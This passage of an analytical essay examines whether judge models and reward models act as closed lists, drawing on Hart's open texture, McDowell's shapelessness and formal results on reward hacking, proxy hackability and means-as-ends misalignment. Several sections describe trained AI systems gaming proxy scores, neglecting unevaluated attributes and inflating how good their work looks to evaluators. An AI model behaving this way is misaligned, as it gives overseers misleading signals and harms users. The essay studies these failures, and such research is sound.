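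Quiet and children's enjoyment are both familiar concerns, and either could have been on a list from the start. But the council has no ranking for some of the states in which the two conflict. The gap is therefore in the utility function U, which the model assumes has a value at every state, and it can exist even if the list of attributes is finite and complete.

Making the attributes very broad removes the need to add entries for new kinds of cases, but it can leave a state without a definite value. For example, if the only coordinate is "community well-being", nothing yet determines how much well-being there is in a park with toy cars in it.

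This weakens the omission argument less than it might seem. The proof of Theorem 1 uses the proxy and the constraint but not U, so a system that maximized quiet alone would still reduce the children's enjoyment to its minimum if the two competed and the other assumptions held. The claim that people end up worse off does depend on their ranking of states. Neth's condition of Actual Balance, for instance, compares the starting state with states in which an omitted attribute is at its lowest. But a council may have no view on many moderate trades between quiet and enjoyment and still be sure that a silent park with no children is worse than the park it has now. The omission argument is about such extremes, and Hart notes that even very general standards, such as a "fair rate" for a public service, have plain cases there.

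The council's aim may already have been settled before it voted. To find out, one might ask what its members would have said if someone had mentioned toy cars when they made the rule. Bix observes that Hart could have told judges to ask this, or to search the legislative records, and did neither. If the members would all have given the same answer for the same reasons, it seems fair to say that they already had the aim and hadn't expressed it, and the models can include an aim of this kind. If the members' answer would have depended on who spoke first, or on whether they had just been discussing noise or playgrounds, they did not yet have an aim for the models to include.

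### Does purpose guide the plain cases too?

Lon Fuller, a legal philosopher at Harvard, had already criticized an earlier version of Hart's view in *Positivism and Fidelity to Law* (1958). He took Hart to mean that each word has a core that stays the same in every context, so a judge has to think about a rule's purpose only when a case falls in the penumbra. Fuller called this "quite untenable" and argued that people need some idea of what a rule is for before they can apply it even to cases that look plain.

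Bix retells one of his examples, a fragment of an order that all improvements must be promptly reported. Nobody can say what counts as an improvement without knowing who gave the order, to whom, and about what. On a hospital ward it might mean a patient's recovery, and in a rented house it might mean a new kitchen. The park rule can raise the same problem. An ambulance that drives in to fetch someone who has collapsed is clearly a vehicle, yet it is hard to believe the council meant to keep it out.

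Hart's 1961 chapter is less exposed to this criticism. Its plain cases are just the familiar ones on which people's judgments agree, and Hart attacks what he calls formalism, the practice of picking out some features of the plain case and treating them as necessary and sufficient whatever else is true. This makes a rule predictable, but it settles future questions "in advance, but also in the dark". The writer of the medicines checklist did this on a small scale by basing the whole score on the features of a good answer to an ordinary question about mixing drugs. That also settled how an answer about the fall would score, although the writer never considered such an answer.

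If Fuller is right, some unforeseen cases are not open. The rubric writer did not foresee the fall, but the purpose of helping this person makes it clear that the fall matters. The toy car case is harder, because knowing that the rule was meant to keep the park peaceful does not settle how much peace the council should give up.

Bix also disagrees with the usual reading of Hart because he thinks Hart's real argument is about policy. Hart does call natural languages "irreducibly open-textured", and he often writes as if the nature of language forced judges to make choices. But judges could avoid choosing by applying a rule by fixed necessary and sufficient conditions, and Hart rejects this because the results would be bad. He also says that we shouldn't want a rule that settles every case in advance, even as an ideal, and he presents this as a separate point from his remarks about language.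 The fringe of a word's meaning also rarely causes trouble in conversation. If a friend in the park points at a toy car and calls it "that vehicle", you may find the word quaint, but you know what she means. The exact boundary matters when people use the word to guide conduct.

Recent work still ties Hart to views about meaning. Toomey (2026), in *Theories of Meaning, Theories of Law*, argues that Hart relied on a moderate theory in which legal words refer to nothing that exists independently of people but have a describable social meaning. This is compatible with much of what Bix says, because one can hold both that words have an unsettled fringe and that it is a policy question whether judges should leave it unsettled until a case arises.

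Bix's reading implies that using ordinary words is not enough to keep a criterion open. A judge can still apply "helpful" as a formalist would. For example, a person who always checked an answer for the same three features and ignored everything else would be using "Which answer is more helpful?" as a checklist, even though the wording of the question had not changed. Whether a trained model does something similar depends on the model.

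### How far the term stretches

Waismann and Hart may not have been writing about the same thing. Bix notes that Waismann's cases are nearly unimaginable, while Hart's legislators could easily have thought of roller skates but happened to be thinking of cars. He suggests connecting the two by imagining an extremely careful drafter who lists dozens of possible vehicles and writes a clause for each. As the drafter covered more cases, the ones left over would look more and more like Waismann's.

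Thornton (2023), in *Closing In on Open Texture*, distinguishes the two men more sharply. Waismann's German phrase was *Porosität der Begriffe*, the porosity of concepts. The English term leaves out the word "concepts", and Thornton argues that this encouraged writers to apply it to laws and other things that Waismann never meant it to cover. By contrast, Vecht (2020), in *Open texture clarified*, concludes that every concept has open texture except those that mathematicians define algebraically. Ogleznev likewise treats open texture as part of an empirical concept from the start, not as a product of surprising events.

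On these wide readings "helpful" certainly has open texture, but so does every item on the medicines checklist. For one item, the grader checks whether the answer names a safer painkiller. The people who wrote that item probably never considered whether an electrical device that numbs the nerves counts as a painkiller. A checklist is a closed list in the sense that its score depends only on the verdicts on its items. The words in the items can still be open-textured, and a grader may have to make a fresh choice about any of them.

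Nearly every criterion therefore contains open-textured words, so showing that one does isn't enough. How often unsettled cases arise and how much depends on them matter more. The park rule works well most days because most things people bring to a park are either obviously vehicles or obviously not. Assistants such as Claude and ChatGPT receive requests on almost any subject, and "helpful" has to cover them all. Unsettled cases of Hart's everyday kind should come up more often with "helpful" than with "vehicle", even if bizarre cases, such as a dead cat coming back to life, never happen.

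### Which difficulties of "helpful" and "harmless" are which?

Open texture accounts for only some of the difficulties people have when they judge answers by words like "helpful" and "harmless". A practical way to tell these difficulties apart is to ask what would settle a given case.

| Question | Kind of difficulty | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| How much reassurance can an answer contain before it becomes less helpful? | Vagueness | A more exact rule, such as a limit of two sentences |
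| Should the answer about warfarin deal with the fall? | Omitted item | Pointing out the fall |
| Is this dose of paracetamol harmless for someone on warfarin? | Ignorance of fact | Medical evidence |
| Where assisted dying is legal, is it harmful to explain how to apply? | Disagreement about values | One side persuading the other, or someone with authority choosing |
| Is it harmless to write to a widower every night in the voice of his late wife? | Open texture, at least at first | A decision, once the facts are known |

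Under the more exact rule about reassurance, two sentences will be too few for some people and too many for others. But reassurance is a familiar attribute, and a writer can list it with or without an exact limit.

Most people who disagree about assisted dying have already thought about the case. They may use "harmful" in the same way but differ over what is bad for a person, or over how much weight a person's own choice should get. Each side could in principle have a complete list of attributes and a utility for every state, and the omission theorems would then apply to each side separately. The disagreement undermines the assumption that the proxy stands in for a single utility function.

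The widower's case is closer to "mother". People who object to an impersonation usually assume that it deceives someone, or that the person impersonated could object. But the widower arranged the letters himself and knows what they are, and his wife is dead. Some of the remaining doubt comes from not knowing whether he sleeps better or stops seeing his friends. Suppose, however, that he does both, and says he wouldn't have it any other way. People may then know everything relevant about him and still be unable to tell from their earlier uses of "harmless" whether the word applies.

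The word "helpful" has a similar presupposition, since helping people normally means serving aims they already had. Someone who has consulted an assistant every day for years may have taken some of their aims from its answers, and it is unclear whether an answer that serves those aims is helpful in the usual sense. The problem isn't entirely new, because teachers and parents also shape the aims of the people they help, so it is more like the roller skates than the resurrected cat.

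A question can also move from one row of the table to another. If letters from the dead become common, people will argue about them and may split into two settled camps, which would make the question a disagreement about values. Or they may come to agree that such letters are harmful unless the reader can easily stop them. A rubric for such letters that didn't mention stopping them would then have an ordinary omitted item, which would serve as attribute k in the proof of Theorem 1.

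The argument's premise therefore does not hold only for features whose relevance is unsettled, and only while it stays unsettled. Many known failures involved features whose relevance was never in question. For example, crowdworkers rewarded replies with dead links, though they would have agreed at once that links in a helpful reply should work.

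## Is a fixed judge model a closed list under another name?

A word such as "harmless" can leave a case open until people decide it. A fixed judge is a judge model whose weights and instructions do not change during training, and it leaves no case open. It gives a score to any of the letters to the widower in his late wife's voice, and it would have given the same score on the first day of training. A fixed judge therefore seems to turn an open word back into a closed list.

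"Closed list" can mean several things, though, and it helps to ask three separate questions:

1. Does the wording of the criterion list the attributes that count?
2. Does the score depend on a fixed set of features inside the judge?
3. Does the judge's input show the attribute at all?

### A review of a plumber

Suppose a user tells an assistant that a local plumber flooded their kitchen and refused to come back, and asks for a one-star review. The assistant drafts two versions, and a judge model is given the conversation and both drafts and has to choose the less harmful one. In fact, the plumber has never been in that kitchen, and the user runs a rival firm.

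This criterion doesn't list any attributes. The judge may also respond strongly to harm to third parties. If the customer had admitted to the lie, the judge might have favored any draft that declined to help. But the conversation reads the same whether the customer's story is true or false, so the score is the same.

| Criterion and attribute | Wording lists what counts? | Fixed features inside the judge? | Input shows the attribute? | Can it affect the score? |
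|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicines checklist, the fall | yes | yes | yes | no |
| "Which answer is more helpful?", the fall | no | yes | yes | yes |
| "Which review is less harmful?", the truth of the story | no | yes | no | no |

All three judges have fixed features, but the attribute can affect the score in only one case. So fixed features alone don't show that a judge omits anything.

A missing input does make the judge act as a closed list. Write s for the full state of the world, o(s) for the transcript that the judge receives, and f for the judge, so that the score is f(o(s)). Two states that produce the same transcript get the same score, even if they differ greatly for the plumber. Step 2 in the proof of Theorem 1, where lowering the omitted attribute does not reduce the proxy score, then holds exactly. Rewording the criterion can't help, because the judge would apply the new words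 to the same transcript.

The judge can still respond to signs of risk. It might give a higher score to a draft that keeps to what the customer saw, or to an assistant that asks for the date and the invoice. Training on these scores would then encourage caution about reviews in general. But an assistant that could look up the plumber's records would not score higher for doing so unless the search, or something it found, appeared in the transcript.

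*When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) examines the same problem for human evaluators who observe only part of what an AI system does. Training on their feedback favors whatever looks best to them. If this differs from what is actually best, the trained system makes things look better than they are (deceptive inflation), gives up some real value to make its good work more visible (overjustification), or does both. The crowdworkers who rewarded dead links were in a similar position because they saw the links but not the pages behind them.

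### A verdict for every possible text

Even when the transcript shows everything relevant, one can argue that a fixed judge is closed. The town council that banned vehicles could wait until a toy car turned up to decide how much quiet to give up for it. With a fixed judge, nothing is left to decide later, because its weights already determine a score for every text it could receive. If the vocabulary has 128,000 tokens (the words and pieces of words that make up a language model's input) and the input is 1,000 tokens long, there are about 10^5107 such texts, and in principle the judge could be written as a table with one row for each.

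This argument also applies when the judge gives each of two answers a probability of 0.5. *Constitutional AI* uses that probability as a label like any other, so the preference model learns that the two answers are about equally good.

*Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) defines ambiguity collapse as a language model settling on one interpretation of a term that has several legitimate ones. Constitutions are one of its case studies. A constitution's principles have to be general to apply widely, so someone has to choose between readings of "harmful" or "biased", and the developers in effect delegate this choice to a model. Making several judges agree would not remove Gur-Arieh and colleagues' worry, because the agreement could make one defensible reading look like the only one.

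This argument refutes the view that an open-textured word makes the training signal open. A fixed judge gives the widower's letters a definite score even if people haven't settled whether the word applies to them. If they settle the question later, the judge will still score such letters as it did before.

A judge can be completely fixed and still depend on everything in the text it scores, so being fixed doesn't make it a list of attributes. Each row of the imagined table is a whole text, so two answers that differ by only one word can get different scores. The medicines checklist, by contrast, gives the same score to all answers with the same five verdicts.

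A similar function appears in the debate over whether morality consists of principles. Most moral philosophers accept that two actions can't differ morally without differing in some other respect. This implies that some function maps complete non-moral descriptions of actions to moral verdicts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) reports general agreement that this function doesn't count as a moral principle, because it is massively disjunctive, includes a great deal of irrelevant information and explains nothing. The table of a judge's verdicts has the same faults. Its existence doesn't show that anyone could write down what the judge counts as harmful.

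### A sum of 4,096 numbers

A more specific argument starts from how reward models work. A reward model is a model that gives an answer a single number for use in training, as the preference model in *Constitutional AI* does. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the usual design is a language model with a small extra layer at the end. The language model turns the conversation and the answer into a row of numbers, its final hidden state. The extra layer multiplies each number by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

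r = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w_d h_d + b.

*Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives d as 2,048 for one small model and 4,096 for a larger one. The formula also fits a judge that chooses between "(A)" and "(B)". A standard language model scores each possible next token with a weighted sum of the same hidden state. Subtracting B's score from A's gives the log odds of A against B, which is therefore also a weighted sum of that hidden state.

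This looks very much like the vector of attributes in the omission models. The score depends on finitely many numbers with fixed weights, so nothing can change it without changing at least one of those numbers.

But each of the numbers h₁ to h_d is a complicated function of the entire text, computed by all the layers below. They are not attributes of the world, and none of them has to stand for bleeding risk or courtesy. Nor does d limit how many attributes can affect the score. For example, the true value of the ranked feed is a single number, the sum of four attributes. Lowering any one of them lowers the total, even though nobody can recover the four attributes from a total of 20. The same would be true of a sum of ten thousand attributes.

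*Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) relies on a related fact, that d numbers can form many more than d different patterns. It breaks a hidden state of d numbers down into a much larger set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Each feature is one of these patterns, which is a direction in the space of hidden states.

Experiments with reward models also find no one-to-one match between directions and attributes. Luo and colleagues kept a small reward model's features fixed and used about 550,000 comparisons to find the main directions in which preferred and rejected answers differ. They then scored answers with each of the top hundred directions alone. One direction was the most accurate on humor, with 96 percent of test pairs right, and tied for the most accurate on user-friendliness, with 80 percent. Another was the most accurate on both storytelling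 and linguistic creativity.

Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, compared the directions for helpfulness, safety, correctness and verbosity in a larger reward model. The cosine similarities between them ranged from 0.53 to 0.92, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means unrelated ones. Moving this model's hidden state towards "helpful" therefore also moves it towards "verbose".

The weights of the last layer reveal little about what the score depends on. For one pair of answers, Nadaf replaced the output of each component, one at a time, with the output it had produced for the worse answer. The last layers had added most to the final sum, about 5.6 points from the largest component, but replacing their output hardly changed the score. Replacing the output of a component in the first layer changed it by about 30 points. Nadaf tested only one pair for each quality in each of two models, so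 the exact numbers mean little, but they illustrate that the final sum comes at the end of a long calculation and that its terms are not a list of reasons for the score.

Luo and colleagues also trained a single scoring rule in the ordinary way on the same features and comparisons. It got only 51 percent of the user-friendliness pairs right, about the same as chance, while the best of a hundred directions got 80 percent. Picking the best direction by its score on 80-odd test pairs inflates that score, but luck alone would rarely take it past 70 percent. So the model's features contained information about user-friendliness that the ordinary score barely used. A judge model can detect an attribute and still give it almost no weight, and neither the wording of the criterion nor the number of features would reveal this.

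### Must a learned word follow a pattern?

The judge would be a closed list in a more interesting sense if an evaluative word always corresponded to a pattern that one could state in descriptive terms. The judge might then have learned that pattern, and a patient drafter could in principle write it into a rubric.

In a 1981 article, the philosopher John McDowell argued that there need be no such pattern. He accepted that two acts can't differ in value without differing in some other way. But he held that however many acts we collect under an evaluative word, there may be no way to say what unites them without using evaluative terms. Philosophers call a concept shapeless if the things it covers have nothing in common that we can describe in other terms. Väyrynen, in *Shapelessness in Context*, quotes Margaret Little's examples for "cruel". It can be cruel to kick a dog, to tease someone who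 is easily hurt or to forget a friend when sending out party invitations, but the pain a doctor causes with a spinal tap is not cruel.

If "harmful" is shapeless, every descriptive checklist for it will be wrong somewhere, however long it gets. This would be a deeper problem than the gap in the medicines checklist, which one more item could fix.

Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith reject shapelessness in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns*. They begin with the way descriptive facts change moral judgments. We hear that someone broke a promise and think it wrong. We learn that this saved a life and think it right, and then that many more people died as a result, and return to our first view. Tsu (2012), in *Shapelessness and predication supervenience*, sets out their main argument:

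1. People learn a word such as "right" or "game" from a finite number of cases.
2. They can then apply it to new cases.
3. The best explanation is that the cases have something in common that the learners have picked up, even if it is enormously complex.

The common feature may be disjunctive. Some games involve competition, others luck and others skill, so what all games share might be having at least one of several such properties. Jackson, Pettit and Smith add that if right actions had nothing descriptive in common, it would be incredible that people apply the word "right" as consistently as they do.

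Tsu collects several replies. Jay Garfield argues that a pattern has to be short and clear for people to learn it, yet nobody has produced one for "game". Another reply draws on the psychologist Eleanor Rosch, who found that people identify robins as birds faster than they do penguins. They may have learned what typical birds are like instead of something that all birds share. McDowell would answer that users of a word agree because they share interests, feelings and a sense of what resembles what. An outsider without these could watch them use the word for years and still misapply it.

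Language models weaken Garfield's objection, at least as a general claim about learning, because they learn from finite text regularities that are far too complex for anyone to state. A fixed judge's verdicts are a function of the text, so Jackson, Pettit and Smith's conclusion is true of it almost by construction, whether the judge works by typical examples or in some other way. But this function is the enormous table again, and McDowell need not deny that it exists.

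A judge model that applied "cruel" well to new cases wouldn't refute McDowell either. He doubted that someone could master such a word from purely descriptive features, without the outlook that gives the word its point. A language model learns from text in which people constantly call things cruel, kind, unfair and generous, so it doesn't learn from descriptive features alone.

The argument from finite cases supports the claim that a learner follows some pattern, but many patterns agree on any finite set of cases and differ elsewhere. A judge and the people it stands in for could agree on every comparison anyone has checked and then disagree about a new kind of answer. Optimization during training readily produces such answers. If people's own usage doesn't settle the new case, there may be no fact about whether the judge or the people have the pattern right.

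Väyrynen distinguishes two versions of shapelessness. On the weaker version, the meaning of "harmful" doesn't contain a descriptive pattern, so a rubric writer can't get a complete checklist by reflecting on the word but might still find one by investigation. On the stronger version, the things the word covers have no descriptive unity at all, so investigation can't produce a complete checklist either. Väyrynen finds no direct argument for the stronger version in the literature and notes that McDowell claimed only to be removing a "prejudice" against it.

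Väyrynen also thinks many ordinary words work the same way. McNaughton and Rawling, in *Naturalism and Normativity*, give the example of tin openers, which are physical objects but can't be grouped using only the terms of physics. "Painkiller" may be similar, in which case the medicines checklist was never purely descriptive.

Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge, who defend moral principles, make a claim that would support the omission models more directly. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they hold that reliable moral knowledge is possible only if finitely many considerations can serve as reasons, and finitely many conditions can strengthen or cancel them. If they are right, good moral judgment depends on a finite list, even if nobody has written it down. Critics reply that a wise person's skill can fail in entirely new circumstances, so her success elsewhere doesn't require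 a complete list.

Even a finite list of reasons might not fit the models' assumption that more of an attribute is always better. Humor, like reassurance, violates this assumption because being funny can count in favor of a remark in one situation and against it in another.

### A proof that seems to cover every judge

*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* would make these distinctions unnecessary if its main claim held as stated. Wang and Huang claim to prove that an optimized AI system will put too little effort into whatever its evaluation doesn't cover, whatever the training method, and they name Constitutional AI among the methods. The proof uses four axioms:

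1. The quality of an output is a vector of N numbers, q₁ to q_N, with N at least 2.
2. The evaluation maps this vector to K numbers, with K smaller than N. The mapping can take any form.
3. The system's effort responds to the evaluation.
4. Total effort is limited to a budget B.

A fifth axiom, about systems that use tools, is needed for a later result. The true value W is the sum of the qualities, each multiplied by a positive weight w_i. More effort on a quality always improves it, with diminishing returns.

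Wang and Huang then assume that the system behaves as if it maximized a similar sum with different weights, which they call effective weights. These are λr_i + (1 − λ)w_i for the K qualities the evaluation covers and (1 − λ)w_i for all the others. The positive weight r_i is the one the evaluation gives to a covered quality, and λ, between 0 and 1, measures how much the evaluation drives the system's behavior, as opposed to the goals the system has already absorbed.

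Proposition 1 has three parts. First, the system puts no more effort into an uncovered quality than the best allocation would, and strictly less if both allocations give every quality some effort. Second, the system's overall allocation differs from the best one. Third, its result has a lower true value than the best allocation would produce. To prove this, Wang and Huang divide each quality's effective weight by its true weight. This ratio is 1 − λ for every uncovered quality and larger for every covered one, so effort moves towards the covered qualities.

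In the medicines question, suppose an assistant divides 10 units of effort between explaining the interaction, which the evaluation covers, and dealing with the fall, which it doesn't. The quality of each part is the square root of the effort put into it, both true weights are 1, r₁ is 1, and λ is 0.5. The effective weights are then 1 and 0.5. The assistant puts 8 units into the interaction and 2 into the fall, for a true value of 4.24, whereas an even split would have given 4.47. This loss is milder than in Theorem 1, where the omitted attribute falls to its minimum, because the assistant has absorbed some concern for the fall.

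Suppose we replace the evaluation with a judge that returns a single number equal to W. One is smaller than two, so this judge satisfies Axiom 2 as Wang and Huang word it. But an assistant that maximizes a mixture of that number and W simply maximizes W, so it splits its effort evenly, without distortion. The four axioms therefore don't imply Proposition 1.

The proof works only because the formula for the effective weights gives uncovered qualities no reward, which is a separate assumption. K is used here for both how many numbers the signal contains and how many qualities affect it, and these can be very different for a single overall score.

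Wang and Huang consider the objection that one overall score could cover everything. They reply that a single score gives only one dimension of feedback, however large the model behind it, and so loses most of the information about the N qualities. The system can optimize only in the direction in which the score rises fastest, and every direction at right angles to it is "uncontrolled".

The score discards information that optimization doesn't need. If the score equals W, the score and true value rise fastest in the same direction. Directions at right angles to this one are trades, such as one unit less quality on the interaction for one unit more on the fall. These trades don't change true value, so leaving them uncontrolled does no harm.

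The paper's section on robustness and limitations doesn't close this gap. For nonlinear goals, it replaces the weights with local rates of change, but uncovered qualities still earn no reward. It allows that effort on covered qualities may also improve uncovered ones, which weakens the result. It then lists three conditions under which the framework fails: only one quality matters, the evaluation has at least as many dimensions as there are qualities, or the system doesn't respond to evaluation. The list omits the case where a score has fewer dimensions than there are qualities but still ranks outcomes correctly.

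No real judge returns exactly the true value, so Wang and Huang could fairly say that every realistic score will distort something. But the distortion would come from wrong weights, and counting dimensions doesn't show which weights are wrong or by how much. One of their corollaries wrongly states that the system neglects a covered quality whenever the evaluation gives it less than its true weight. In the example, lowering r₁ from 1 to 0.5 makes the effective weights 0.75 for the interaction and 0.5 for the fall. The assistant then spends 6.9 units on the interaction, still well above the best amount of 5, because the evaluation gives the fall even less weight.

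Proposition 1 does apply where the score gives an attribute no weight. The truth of the plumber story is such an attribute if checking it takes effort and leaves no trace in the transcript. If the transcript does show an attribute, someone has to find out whether the score responds to it. Nadaf has turned Wang and Huang's measure of distortion into code that estimates how well an evaluation covers each of several qualities. Nadaf also proposes testing this by deliberately leaving one quality out of a reward model's training, training a language model against that reward model, and seeing whether the quality that gets worse is the one the code predicted. Nobody has reported running this test. The user also has to supply the list of qualities, so the code could reveal that a judge ignores the fall only if someone had already thought of it.

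## What becomes of the omission result when a judge gives every attribute some weight?

A judge that reads whole answers may give some weight to every attribute people care about, including the fall in the warfarin question. Lowering any attribute then reduces the proxy's value, so step 2 in the proof of Theorem 1 fails. How much protection this gives depends on how large that reduction becomes as the attribute gets worse.

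### One trade-off, three judges

Let x measure how well an assistant deals with what users ask, and y how well it deals with dangers they haven't mentioned, such as the fall. The two compete for limited effort, so x + y ≤ 0, and neither can go below −10. True utility is

U = −e^(−x) − e^(−y).

Each term is close to zero when its attribute is high and falls steeply when the attribute is low, so a surplus adds little to U while a shortage reduces it greatly. The best feasible state is (0, 0), where U = −2. All three judges below favor using the whole budget, so training ends at a point where y = −x.

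The first judge ignores y and gives a score of −e^(−x). This score rises with x, so training ends at (10, −10), where U is about −22,026. If y could fall to −20, U would end at about −485 million, and as in Theorem 2, the loss would grow without limit if y could keep falling.

The second judge gives y a small positive weight ε and scores −e^(−x) − εe^(−y). With y = −x, this becomes −e^(−x) − εe^x. A little more x now gains e^(−x) per unit and loses εe^x. At (0, 0) with ε = 0.01, the gain is 1 and the loss only 0.01, so training trades y away. The gain shrinks and the loss grows until the two are equal:

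e^(−x) = εe^x, so e^(2x) = 1/ε and x = ½ ln(1/ε).

At that point e^x = 1/√ε, so U = −(√ε + 1/√ε). For ε = 0.01, training stops at x ≈ 2.3 with a utility of −10.1, whether the lower limit on y is −10 or −1,000.

This is far better than −22,026 but not necessarily good. A world that started at (−1, −1), with a utility of −5.4, would end up worse off. Smaller weights do more damage. A weight of one in a million lowers utility to about −1,000.

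The third judge is the same as the second, with ε = 0.01, except that its score stops responding to further harm to y once y falls below −2.5. At the second judge's stopping point, the third judge's score is −0.20. At (10, −10), the x term is almost zero and the y term is stuck at 0.01 × e^2.5, or about 0.12, so the third judge gives this disastrous outcome a higher score, −0.12.

| Judge | Where optimization ends | Judge's score there | True utility |
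|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores y | (10, −10) | almost 0 | −22,026 |
| Gives y a weight of 0.01 | (2.3, −2.3) | −0.20 | −10.1 |
| Same weight, no response below y = −2.5 | (10, −10) | −0.12 | −22,026 |

The second and third judges would give identical scores in an audit that used only answers with y above −2.5. Both cover y in the ordinary sense, and they differ only in extreme states that may not appear until training produces them.

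Training might not reach those states. The third judge's score dips from −0.200 to −0.204 as y falls from −2.3 to −2.5, so an optimizer that took only tiny uphill steps would stay where it was. An optimizer that jumped from x = 2.3 to x = 2.55 would find a slightly higher score and could climb from there to the disaster.

The third judge also wouldn't need to respond fully to every drop in y to be safe. At the moderate stopping point, x can add at most another 0.1 to its score. If the score kept responding to y down to about −3, the penalty for harm would outweigh that gain, and the disaster would score lower. This works because the remaining gain from x is so small. If the score could rise without limit as x increased, the gain would outweigh any capped penalty once y could fall far enough.

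Yes-or-no rubric items impose such a limit by design. Suppose we add a sixth item to the medicines checklist, "advises the person to get the fall checked", with the same weight as the others. An answer that omits the fall loses a sixth of the score, and so does one that says falls are nothing to worry about on warfarin. The checklist now gives the fall some weight, but it penalizes dangerous advice no more than an omission.

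### Can a proxy and the true goal always agree?

The second judge omits nothing and still ranks some states wrongly. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) ask when a proxy can avoid this. They compare policies, which are rules for choosing actions and may involve chance. Two reward functions are hackable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders, and unhackable otherwise. A tie under either function doesn't count as a disagreement.

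Their example is a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, which the owner values equally. A proxy that counts only the attic and the bedroom omits the kitchen, but it is unhackable as long as the robot either cleans each room or leaves it dirty. To score higher, the robot has to clean more of the two rooms that count, which at least makes up for leaving the kitchen dirty. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen together.

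Random policies remove the protection in the first case. A robot that cleans only the attic, on half of all days, has a proxy value and a true value of 0.5 per day. One that cleans only the kitchen, every day, has a proxy value of 0 and a true value of 1, so the proxy ranks it lower even though its true value is higher.

Skalse and colleagues' Theorem 1 generalizes this to any set of policies with some volume, such as the set of all random policies, or all policies whose proxy value is within a small margin of the best. Two reward functions are unhackable on such a set only if they rank its policies in the same order or at least one of them gives every policy in the set the same value. The paper's abstract mentions only the second possibility.

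The reason is geometric. A policy's expected reward is the sum, over states and actions, of each action's reward times how often the policy takes it. For each reward function, this sum therefore rises fastest in one fixed direction in the space of these frequencies. If two reward functions have different directions, moving in some third direction raises one expected reward and lowers the other, and any set of policies with volume in this space contains two that differ in that direction.

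A finite set of policies may not have this room. Skalse and colleagues prove that for finite sets there is always an unhackable proxy that distinguishes some policies but doesn't rank them all as the true reward does. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds the missing condition that the policies' frequencies must not all lie on one line. With two policies, for example, a proxy that distinguishes them can only match the true ranking or reverse it.

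The result about random policies doesn't strictly apply to a language model, even though the model samples its words at random. The weights of a network can represent only a small subset of all possible policies for writing text, and that subset has no volume in the theorem's sense. Skalse and colleagues show by example that some infinite sets without volume allow interesting unhackable pairs and others don't.

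Hackability also doesn't measure damage, which is the larger limitation. If the second judge gave y a weight of 0.99 instead of 0.01, it would still rank some states differently from true utility, but optimizing it would lower utility by less than 0.0001. Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict", partly because it also counts policies with high true reward and low proxy reward, which an optimizer is unlikely to find. Their example is that an agent learning to wash dishes probably won't solve climate change in the process. Even so, they consider learned rewards almost certainly hackable and recommend validating any policy trained on one before deploying it.

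### A small reward for a means

A small error can do enormous damage even when no attribute is missing. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives an example with three states: a common state with reward 0, an instrumental goal with reward −1, and a terminal goal with a large reward M.

A hypothetical research group lives on grants and spends most of its time waiting for a call for proposals. Writing a proposal is unpleasant, but submitting it brings in the grant, and the group goes back to waiting. While writing, the group can also keep polishing instead of submitting.

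Suppose M is 100 and the wait lasts 98 steps on average. A group that always submits earns 99 in a cycle of 100 steps, or 0.99 per step. Suppose also that the proxy matches the true reward except that it gives 5 per step for writing instead of −1. Under the proxy, submitting earns 105 per cycle, or 1.05 per step, but polishing forever earns 5 per step. A system that maximizes the proxy therefore never submits, and its true reward is −1 per step, the lowest possible. Any proxy reward for writing above about 1.01 would have the same effect.

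Marklund and colleagues prove a general version for this three-state example. Their proxy mixes the true reward for being in a state with the state's value, which includes the rewards expected to follow. However small the share of value in the mixture, maximizing the proxy gives the worst possible result if M is large enough and the waits are long enough.

Such mixtures can arise when a system learns a reward from people's choices. Someone comparing two short clips of behavior may prefer the one that seems likely to lead to a better outcome, but the standard learning method assumes that the choice reflects only what happens in the clips. Marklund and colleagues prove that if the clips show single steps and the data are unlimited, the method learns the value of each state, up to a constant, instead of its reward.

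A judge of helpfulness could make a similar mistake. Preferring a clarifying question to a hasty answer is often right, because the question leads to a better answer. But if training added up a separate score for every turn, an assistant might score highest by asking questions and never answering.

According to Marklund and colleagues, the damage is likely in environments where the most rewarding states can't recur often but some unrewarding state on the way to them can. They leave a general theorem to future work and expect their exact definition of a mixture to be too restrictive for real systems.

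The second judge got a weight wrong by a factor of 100 and did far less harm, because the two scores respond differently to extremes. In the grant example, each hour of writing adds the same amount to the proxy, so nothing keeps the system from writing all the time. In the two-attribute example, each further loss of y lowers the second judge's score by more than the last.

### How much must a safe objective contain?

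In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, the same three researchers do not use attributes. They define an outcome as a whole history of observations, and the true reward function gives each outcome a number between −1 and 1. They ask how much information about this function a proxy must contain for a very capable agent to maximize the proxy safely. One of their examples is a proxy derived from a constitution.

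Their lower bound, in bits, is

(1/p) × [v log₂(v/q) + (1 − v) log₂((1 − v)/(1 − q))].

Here v is the lowest expected reward that counts as safe. The number q, which is close to zero, is the expected reward plus half its standard deviation for an agent that maximizes an objective unrelated to the true one. The number p is the highest probability, averaged over the environments the agent might face, with which it could bring about any one outcome.

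If v is 0.5 and q is 0.001, the bracket is about 4 bits. If p is one in a billion, the proxy then needs at least 4 billion bits, or half a gigabyte. Marklund and colleagues expect realistic requirements to be much larger, and suggest millions or billions of terabytes for an agent that maintains a company's software.

The right figure to compare with this bound is the amount of information the judge can hold, not the length of its constitution, because the judge also uses what it has learned about people's preferences from their writing. A judge with 100 billion weights of 16 bits each can hold at most 200 gigabytes. By the researchers' estimate, then, no judge of that size could make such an agent safe, however many attributes its score responded to.

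The estimate makes the strong assumption that the rewards of different outcomes are independent, so that learning one outcome is terrible would give no information about any other. Judge models are useful largely because people's preferences about different outcomes are related. For example, knowing that people don't want to bleed to death helps a judge evaluate a huge number of outcomes.

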